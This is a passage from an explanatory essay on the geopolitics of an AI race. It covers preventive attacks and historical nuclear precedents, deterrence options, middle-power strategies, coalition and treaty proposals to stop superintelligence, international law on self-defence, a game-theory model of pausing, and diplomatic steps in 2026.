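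War could also start over Taiwan, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis over the island more likely to end in fighting. Delaney adds that attacks on data centres in America would seem much less outlandish if China and the United States were already at war there. This is probably a more realistic danger than a surprise attack in peacetime, since neither government would have to start a war over AI alone.

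### What earlier preventive attacks suggest

States have faced similar decisions about nuclear weapons. In each of these cases, a stronger state considered attacking a weaker one that did not yet have a usable nuclear arsenal:

| Target | How it could have hit back | What the stronger state did |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–50 | By invading Western Europe | The United States decided not to attack |
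| China, 1963–64 | By attacking American allies or forces in Asia | The United States decided not to attack |
| Iraq, 1981 | Hardly at all, as it was already at war with Iran | Israel destroyed its reactor |
| Iran, 2025 | By firing missiles at Israel and American bases | Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites |

After 1945, some American officers and intellectuals wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had many atomic bombs. President Truman's government rejected the idea. In a 1950 review, officials doubted that an atomic attack alone would make the Soviet Union surrender, and feared that the Soviet army could still take most of Europe and Asia. They also thought many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

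In 1963 Kennedy's envoy, Averell Harriman, asked whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would help stop China from getting the bomb, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. In 1964 officials in Washington concluded that an attack would probably only delay China, and that a small Chinese arsenal would not greatly change the balance of power. That September, President Johnson and his senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, and China tested one a month later.

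Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, before the Iraqis had loaded it with fuel, because bombing it later could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Israeli leaders thought this was their last chance to strike, which is how theories of preventive war predict a declining state will reason. The raid destroyed the reactor, but Iraq then began a secret and much larger effort to enrich uranium. Historians still disagree about whether the raid slowed Iraq's nuclear program overall.

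In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, scientists and commanders, and the United States bombed three of the sites nine days later. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and some at an American base in Qatar. American estimates of how long the attacks had delayed Iran's nuclear programme ranged from a few months to two years, and international inspectors could no longer account for Iran's most highly enriched uranium. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in 2026.

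The targets' ability to retaliate partly explains when the stronger state attacked. It held back when the target could have overrun its allies or drawn it into a major land war, and attacked when the likely response was bearable. But Iran could do far more damage than Iraq, and its enemies attacked anyway. In the Chinese case, American doubts about the value of an attack seem to have mattered about as much as fear of the response. Four cases are too few to separate these causes.

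None of these targets had a nuclear arsenal that could survive an attack and devastate the attacker's cities, as China and the United States do today. Soviet officials considered bombing China's nuclear sites during the 1969 border conflict, but China already had a few nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union did not attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but that example mainly shows what a superpower may do to a country that can't retaliate in kind.

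Nuclear weapons are much less effective at deterring secret sabotage than open attack. Around 2010, a computer worm called Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges without starting a war. Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. A state could sabotage an AI project in a similar way, but the laboratory might recover even faster if it had copies of its models and enough chips elsewhere.

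If a state trailing in AI attacked the leader, it would be fighting a country at least as strong as itself, as Japan did when it attacked the United States in 1941. Mueller cites Japan as an example of a government desperate enough to start a disastrous war, and thinks China's leaders might feel similarly if they faced a decisive defeat in AI. Japan's leaders knew that the United States was stronger but thought that waiting would only make their position worse, so a rival's weakness is not a reliable safeguard against attack.

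### Three ways to avert an attack

Mueller groups the ways to discourage a preventive attack into protection, threats and reassurance. A government would probably use all three, because each affects a different part of the attacker's decision. However, some of the measures interfere with each other.

A state can protect its AI projects by defending or hiding them, or by having enough spare capacity to survive the loss of a few sites. These measures take up resources immediately and may slow the projects down, and an attacker can still target whichever weak point remains. Even good defences may not deter an attack that takes almost no resources to attempt, because a tiny chance of success can make it worthwhile. A hacker can try a thousand times, whereas a bomber crew may get only one chance. Resilience is central to AGI Rideout, the strategy Frelinger and Mueller propose for the United States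 to avoid disaster on the way to advanced AI without trying to win the race or slow it down.

A state can also threaten to retaliate, which may be cheaper than protecting everything and should work fairly well against open military attacks. But a threat to destroy the attacker's own AI projects might not deter a country that was losing the race, because it would gladly lose its projects in exchange for its rival's more advanced ones being destroyed. Mueller compares this to trading a rook for a queen in chess. A threat to respond to minor sabotage with something worse, such as bombing the attacker's cities, would be hard to believe. The victim also can't punish an attacker it can't identify, though attacks small enough to deny usually do less damage.

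Reassurance gives a rival more reason to leave the leader alone. The leader could share technology, be more open about its work, or leave its data centres vulnerable so that rivals could punish it for breaking a promise. Mueller warns that reputations change slowly and that rivals will judge a state more by what it does than by what it says. He thinks rewards work best when they are ongoing and depend on the rival's good behaviour. A single large concession would give the rival little reason to hold back the following year.

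The aims of protecting AI projects and reassuring rivals conflict most sharply over data centres. Supporters of MAIM want governments to leave data centres exposed, because rivals have less to fear from a leader they can stop. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse and harden its AI infrastructure, and to exchange formal promises with China not to attack each other's projects. If superintelligence arrives gradually, as he expects, his approach looks safer, because rivals would have little reason to risk a war and hardening would make sabotage less tempting. If one country were about to make a sudden leap, hardening its data centres might convince a rival that it had to attack before the work was finished.

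Some measures avoid this conflict. Better tracing of cyberattacks would make retaliation more credible without threatening anyone who wasn't planning an attack. Spare power supplies and backup copies of models would help a company recover from sabotage but would do little to help its government disarm China.

Mueller expects major wars between great powers to remain the easiest attacks to deter, because their costs are obvious. Limited, deniable sabotage will look safer to leaders who fear falling behind. He advises them to avoid sabotage unless they are confident it is worthwhile and are ready for the consequences if the victim finds out.

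## What states that can neither build nor strike can do

Most countries could neither build superintelligence nor safely attack a country that was about to. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, a paper from late 2025, examines their options and finds most of them poor.

The paper assumes that no international agreement stops the development of dangerous AI, and it focuses on a future in which AI takes over most AI research. The superpowers would race with heavy state support. The race could end in one superpower's permanent dominance, a war started by a superpower that was losing the race, or a loss of human control that might mean extinction. The paper gives no detailed forecast for a future in which progress stalls before AI can automate research, but it still predicts that middle powers would lose diplomatic leverage if foreign companies automated much of their economies.

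These conclusions depend heavily on the assumption that access to the best AI overwhelmingly determines which states prevail. If nuclear weapons and factories still mattered a lot, middle powers would have more options than the paper describes.

### The Vassal's Wager

A middle power's simplest strategy is to ally with one superpower and hope that it wins. The paper calls this the Vassal's Wager. For it to pay off, the superpower must:

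1. reach superintelligence first;
2. avoid a devastating war with its rivals on the way;
3. keep control of what it builds;
4. respect its ally's sovereignty afterwards, when nobody could make it do so.

If each condition had an 80 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones had, the wager would have about a 41 percent chance of succeeding. But a war or a loss of control would hurt neutral countries too, so those dangers are not a reason to choose neutrality over the alliance.

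Suppose that neither happens, and that a country has a 70 percent chance of keeping its independence if its ally wins, 20 percent if its ally's rival wins, and 50 percent if it stays neutral. The alliance is then the better choice only if the ally has more than a 60 percent chance of winning. Many American allies would probably accept those odds, especially since they could lose American protection today by becoming neutral.

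A better objection is that the ally gives up its means of improving its odds if it supplies chips, bases and diplomatic support without conditions. It then helps speed up the race and gets no guarantee in return.

### Bargaining for guaranteed access

Forethought proposes that allies such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan support the United States against China on condition that they can buy frontier AI on the same terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces. If Washington refused, they would threaten to sell their chips and chip-making equipment to China instead. Forethought admits that governments are nowhere near considering this.

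Allies would have to use this leverage while America still needed their supplies. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that the superpowers will build their own supply chains within a few years. An embargo also works slowly, because the chips a company already owns keep running. If a leader's computing power normally doubles every year, a one-year embargo would leave it with half of what it would have had. That could decide a close race, but an embargo would hardly matter if the leader were a few weeks from building superintelligence.

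The threat to turn to China is also hard to believe when it comes from countries that rely on American troops. Taiwan could hardly arm China, which claims the island as its own. The Netherlands has more freedom, but ASML's most advanced machines depend on light-source technology from its subsidiary in San Diego, so Washington could retaliate by cutting off the parts. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht calls using supply-chain leverage to halt AI "economically suicidal", though he fears that desperate governments might try it.

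Forethought also suggests gentler methods. Middle powers could host data centres for AI companies in exchange for guaranteed access, buy large stakes in those companies once they go public, or use so much AI that losing their business would hurt the companies. Leicht and Ball (2026) favour adopting AI for its own sake in *The Race Worth Winning*, and think middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. But heavy use also makes a country more dependent on its supplier.

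A deal with a company gives a state limited protection against the company's government. The American order of June 2026 that cut foreigners off from Mythos came less than two weeks after Anthropic extended access to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Sam Winter-Levy, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil, 2026).

One view is that the right strategy for these states depends on how fast AI improves and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives. On this view, control of something essential to the AI supply chain is useful in almost every scenario considered. It is most useful when progress is fast and the gap is large, since the leader then has the most reason to restrict access. But a country can't acquire such a position quickly. Taiwan owes its strength in chips to investments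 it made in the early 1980s.

The United Arab Emirates has probably done best out of this kind of bargaining so far. It was the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American project to build AI data centres, and offered capital and energy in return for access to advanced models. Chatham House considers it a valued partner of the United States rather than a vassal, even though it depends on American technology. Few other countries have as much spare money and energy to offer.

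### Building a rival system together

Middle powers could reduce their dependence on the United States and China by building advanced AI together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* cites CERN, the European physics laboratory, and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents for a joint project. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) is also fairly hopeful about cooperation. It argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can keep a meaningful degree of choice.

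The members of a joint project would have money, researchers and electricity to pool, but they would start far behind, because all the countries outside the United States and China had only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power between them in 2025. Airbus took more than 30 years to deliver more aircraft in a year than Boeing. Forethought advises middle powers not to develop their own frontier models.

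A joint project would have to start years before its members needed it, because data centres and power stations take years to build. It could fail if the members disagreed about who should pay for the model or control it, or if the leader's AI began to improve itself while they were still building.

Even a model that never caught up could be good insurance. If America cut the members off, a system one year behind might keep their hospitals and factories running, as long as having the most advanced AI brought only a small advantage. But in an intelligence explosion, a year's delay could make the system almost useless for defence. A project that did catch up would add another competitor to the race, which is one reason some people who worry about AI safety have been reluctant to support it.

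### Playing the superpowers against each other

A country that refuses to choose a side can try to make both superpowers compete for it. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes how South Korea, Singapore and India do this. They delay decisions, side with a superpower on some questions but not others, and act as go-betweens when governments negotiate rules for AI.

This strategy works because each superpower worries about losing a customer or supplier to the other. A country can use it while the superpowers are close rivals. If Chinese AI fell far behind, a threat to buy it would no longer worry Washington. The strategy would also fail if one superpower demanded exclusive loyalty, or if the two agreed on how to treat everyone else.

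After the Shenzhen summit of November 2026, some people feared an agreement of this kind. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), Gideon Rachman calls the meeting "Yalta 2.0", after the 1945 conference at which three great powers discussed the future of other countries. He thinks that the leaders agreed on nothing significant, but that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make smaller countries even more dependent.

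Balancing requires little sacrifice and keeps a country's options open, so it is probably a good strategy for a long, slow race. But it does nothing to stop either superpower from winning.

### A coalition to stop superintelligence

A follow-up to the work on the Vassal's Wager sets out an agreement under which middle powers would try to stop everyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. It doesn't assume that either superpower would cooperate at first.

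Members would strictly control exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and restrict imports of AI services from them. They would also agree on a list of dangerous kinds of AI research and a penalty for each. As a country outside the agreement moved on to more dangerous research, the penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. Members would impose each penalty together, so that no single country would bear all of the target's retaliation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right to use force in self-defence.

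The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of world output and 20 percent of world population. Before then, a country could sign without bearing the full burden of membership or immediately antagonising a superpower. The designers hope that as the coalition grew, joining would become more attractive and staying out more damaging, which would draw in more countries. Eventually one superpower might join to isolate the other, which would then have to follow.

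The population threshold is hard to reach. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have about 30 percent of the world's output at market exchange rates, but only about 9 percent of its people. The European Union and India together would just meet both thresholds. Without India, the coalition would need several other very populous countries.

The trade restrictions could also hurt the members badly at first. If the United States and China stayed outside, the members would be restricting imports from the countries that make the best AI. The designers cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for limiting trade with non-members, but that treaty had American and Russian support, while a coalition of middle powers would be trying to isolate economies as large as its own.

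Timing matters even more. The designers think diplomatic and economic pressure might be enough if countries applied it early. But once a superpower believed superintelligence was within reach, it might accept enormous temporary losses for a chance of total victory, and even complete economic isolation might not stop it.

### Whether self-defence could justify an attack

The coalition would treat the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack. This claim would probably fail under present international law.

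The UN Charter generally forbids states from using force against each other. The Security Council can authorise force, but the United States and China can veto its resolutions. Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself, alone or with others, "if an armed attack occurs". On a strict reading, the state must wait for the attack to begin.

Many governments and lawyers also accept a right of anticipatory self-defence, which lets a state act against an imminent attack. They usually trace it to the *Caroline*, an American steamer supplying rebels in Canada, which British forces burned in American waters in 1837. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that the force it used was proportionate.

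A company that trains an AI system in its own country isn't attacking anyone. To meet Webster's test, the coalition would have to show that someone was about to use the system against its members. An accidental loss of control fits the test even less well, because the state responsible wouldn't intend any harm. Similarly, a country could demand that its neighbour close a dangerously unreliable nuclear reactor near their border but, on the usual view, couldn't bomb the reactor in self-defence.

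Some lawyers interpret imminence more broadly. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed that governments should also consider how much harm an attack would do and whether they would have another chance to prevent it. Both factors would strengthen the case of a coalition that expected extinction within months. But Bethlehem was writing about armed attacks by groups such as terrorists, and his test still requires an expected attack.

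Courts and governments have been wary of extending the right of self-defence further. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor in 1981. In 2005 the International Court of Justice held that Article 51 does not let states use force to protect perceived security interests more generally. In 1996 the court could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful if a state's survival was at stake, but that question concerned which weapons a state may use in self-defence, not whether it may act before anyone plans to attack it.

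The coalition couldn't make such attacks legal by writing a new right into its own treaty. A treaty doesn't bind countries that haven't joined it, and under Article 103 of the UN Charter, members' duties under the Charter override conflicting agreements. The law might change if most governments came to accept them, but the countries most likely to be attacked would object.

Export controls and most sanctions don't depend on a right of self-defence. It is less clear whether cyber sabotage does. An operation that destroyed chips would probably count as a use of force, while one that quietly corrupted a training run might count only as unlawful interference.

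### An agreement led by the superpowers

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of MIRI propose to start with the United States and China, the countries that the coalition would have to coerce. These two would be the first members of the council governing the agreement, and together they would persuade or pressure other countries to join.

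The agreement would ban any new training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms, since these could make small training runs dangerous.

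Scher and colleagues estimate that if America alone paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The agreement therefore has to cover every country, and its last resort against a country that defied it would be to disrupt that country's AI development.

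A similar treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes these measures in detail. Under Article XII, a member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project, seize its chips or destroy its hardware. Except in emergencies, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. It would also have to say publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop, and it could not annex territory or use the attack to change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate. Under Article XV, a country that left the treaty could still be a target.

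Article XII also relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, so it has much the same legal weakness as the coalition's claim. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* admits that its drafters are not well versed in international law. A country that had joined the treaty would at least have accepted the rules in advance, though lawyers might still dispute whether it could consent to a future attack and be held to that consent after leaving.

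The main difference is that under MIRI's plan, America and China could credibly threaten almost any other country that broke the agreement, whereas the other plan would have middle powers threaten two nuclear-armed superpowers. But MIRI's plan can't start until Washington and Beijing both want it, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't yet exist. They expect the council might admit countries with special leverage over AI development, but most middle powers would have little say. A country that controlled part of the chip supply chain could therefore use its position to ask for a seat.

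### When self-interest alone favours a pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out when the superpowers would stop racing without being forced to. In its model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it does, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system. A state that pauses takes full precautions, so it avoids this risk if it wins.

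A state that wins safely gets 1, and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* measures the winner's advantage, so if *W* is 1 the loser gets nothing. If control is lost, each state loses *C*. If both states race or both pause, the front-runner's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + *e*^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead and σ is the uncertainty about the outcome. If the states are equal and σ is 0.1, racing while the rival pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent.

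The model produces four "strategic worlds":

- **Safe Harmony:** both states pause.
- **Preemption:** both race, even if they expect the race to end badly.
- **Trust:** each will pause if it expects the other to pause, and race if it doesn't.
- **Subversion:** the front-runner pauses, but the laggard races to overtake it.

For two equally capable states, the formulas give these thresholds for the cost of losing control:

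| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Uncertainty (σ) | Both race if *C* is below | Pausing depends on trust if *C* is between | Both pause if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 and 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 and 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 and 5.9 | 5.9 |

In the first row, self-interest alone guarantees a pause only if losing control would be almost nine times as bad as winning would be good. A government that expected extinction might well think it that bad. A pause is easier if the winner's advantage is smaller or there is more uncertainty.

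When one state has a large lead, the state in second place is the one that most needs persuading to pause. If the front-runner has a 90 percent chance of winning when both make the same choice, with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, it will pause whenever *C* is above about 1. The laggard has little to lose, so it will keep racing until *C* reaches about 3.7.

The pause in the model is temporary. One of the two states still wins in the end, and if *W* is 1 the other still gets nothing. A mutual pause therefore prevents a loss of control but doesn't protect anyone from the winner. In the formulas, somebody always builds superintelligence, and the uncertainty, σ, only affects how much a lead helps. This is narrower than the uncertainty Roussel and colleagues describe, which is doubt about whether superintelligence is possible.

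Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly fear a loss of control, and cite the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 and President Biden's executive order on AI that year. But President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Roussel and colleagues accept that conditions for a pause still look limited. They also expect that adding more competitors to the model would make a pause harder.

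Middle powers don't appear in the model, but they could change its payoffs by penalising states that race. If two equal states have *W* and *C* both at 1 and σ at 0.1, a state whose rival is pausing gains about 0.07 by racing. A penalty worth more than about 7 percent of the value of winning would therefore make a mutual pause stable. To deter a state whose rival is racing, the penalty would have to exceed about 22 percent. Even a 7 percent penalty is large if the prize is world domination, which suggests that sanctions would work best on superpowers that were already close to pausing.

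### Picking off the members

A superpower could split the coalition by dealing with its members separately. It could offer India a trade deal, threaten Canada with tariffs and warn Poland that it might withdraw its troops. Sharing the burden of retaliation helps only while the members stay together. Leicht praises the proposal for being honest about what stopping superintelligence would require, but considers it "an outright impossible sell" because members could not back out safely and would gain a lot by defecting.

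A coalition member can gain by leaving even if the reward is much smaller than the value it places on the coalition's success. Suppose a country values that success at 100 and thinks that leaving would reduce the chance of success by two percentage points. It would gain by leaving for any reward worth more than 2. If it valued success at 1,000, the reward would have to be worth more than 20.

One of the proposal's designers conceded that its first version did not deal with this problem, and suggested very heavy penalties for defecting. A penalty of 10 would raise the inducement needed to make the first country defect from 2 to 12, though governments might then be more reluctant to join. The designer thought the coalition would ultimately depend on its members' deep conviction. A government that believed superintelligence would mean extinction, or at best American rule and the end of its own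 state, would be much harder to tempt than one that was less worried.

This is a reasonable answer for governments that already hold such beliefs, but few seem to. A coalition would also need those beliefs to survive elections in every important member state.

Critics also doubted that sanctions could stop a superpower that expected to have superintelligence within two to five years. The designer replied that harsh economic measures might slow the superpower and give middle powers time to prepare a military deterrent, which had a good chance of working. The earlier paper was less optimistic. It judged that threats by nuclear-armed middle powers to use their weapons to stop dangerous AI would be very shaky, because the line that would trigger an attack would be unclear and the attack would leave no room for gradual escalation.

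### What middle powers had done by the end of 2026

The largest joint step was a public appeal, which is much milder than a coalition. On 21 September Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Twenty-two political leaders endorsed it, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore and South Africa, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The leaders asked companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, verify compliance and bring governments together when AI reached agreed levels of capability.

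The call is not binding and sets no capability thresholds. It doesn't ask for a slowdown, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* points out. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. By the end of October more than 30 leaders had endorsed it, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

PYMNTS also summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr to back the call with economic pressure. Countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the members of the European Union would let AI companies into their combined markets only if the companies accepted testing and independent audits. Leicht is sceptical. The European Union has repeatedly delayed enforcing its own AI law, and he expects American companies to ask Washington for help whenever foreign rules become a serious burden.

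Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised at the UN to lead work on a global agreement, though his government had not signed the call. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that in October Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, urged like-minded countries to build and govern AI together. In November Norway said it would make frontier AI safety its priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027. Ministers from the region also issued a statement about relying on too few suppliers for critical digital services, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

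Several middle powers moved closer to the United States. On 15 November, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates joined it in signing the San Francisco Declaration, an agreement to protect AI supply chains. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) adds that an American official expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week.

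The declaration condemns economic coercion, but neither report mentions any guarantee that the United States will keep supplying its partners with frontier models. Japan and South Korea may have received private assurances. If not, they strengthened America's supply chain without securing the access that Forethought wants them to demand.

Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates supported both the September call and the November declaration. They evidently saw no conflict between asking for international oversight of AI and helping one superpower secure the means to build it. None of these joint steps included a threat to penalise the United States or China for racing.
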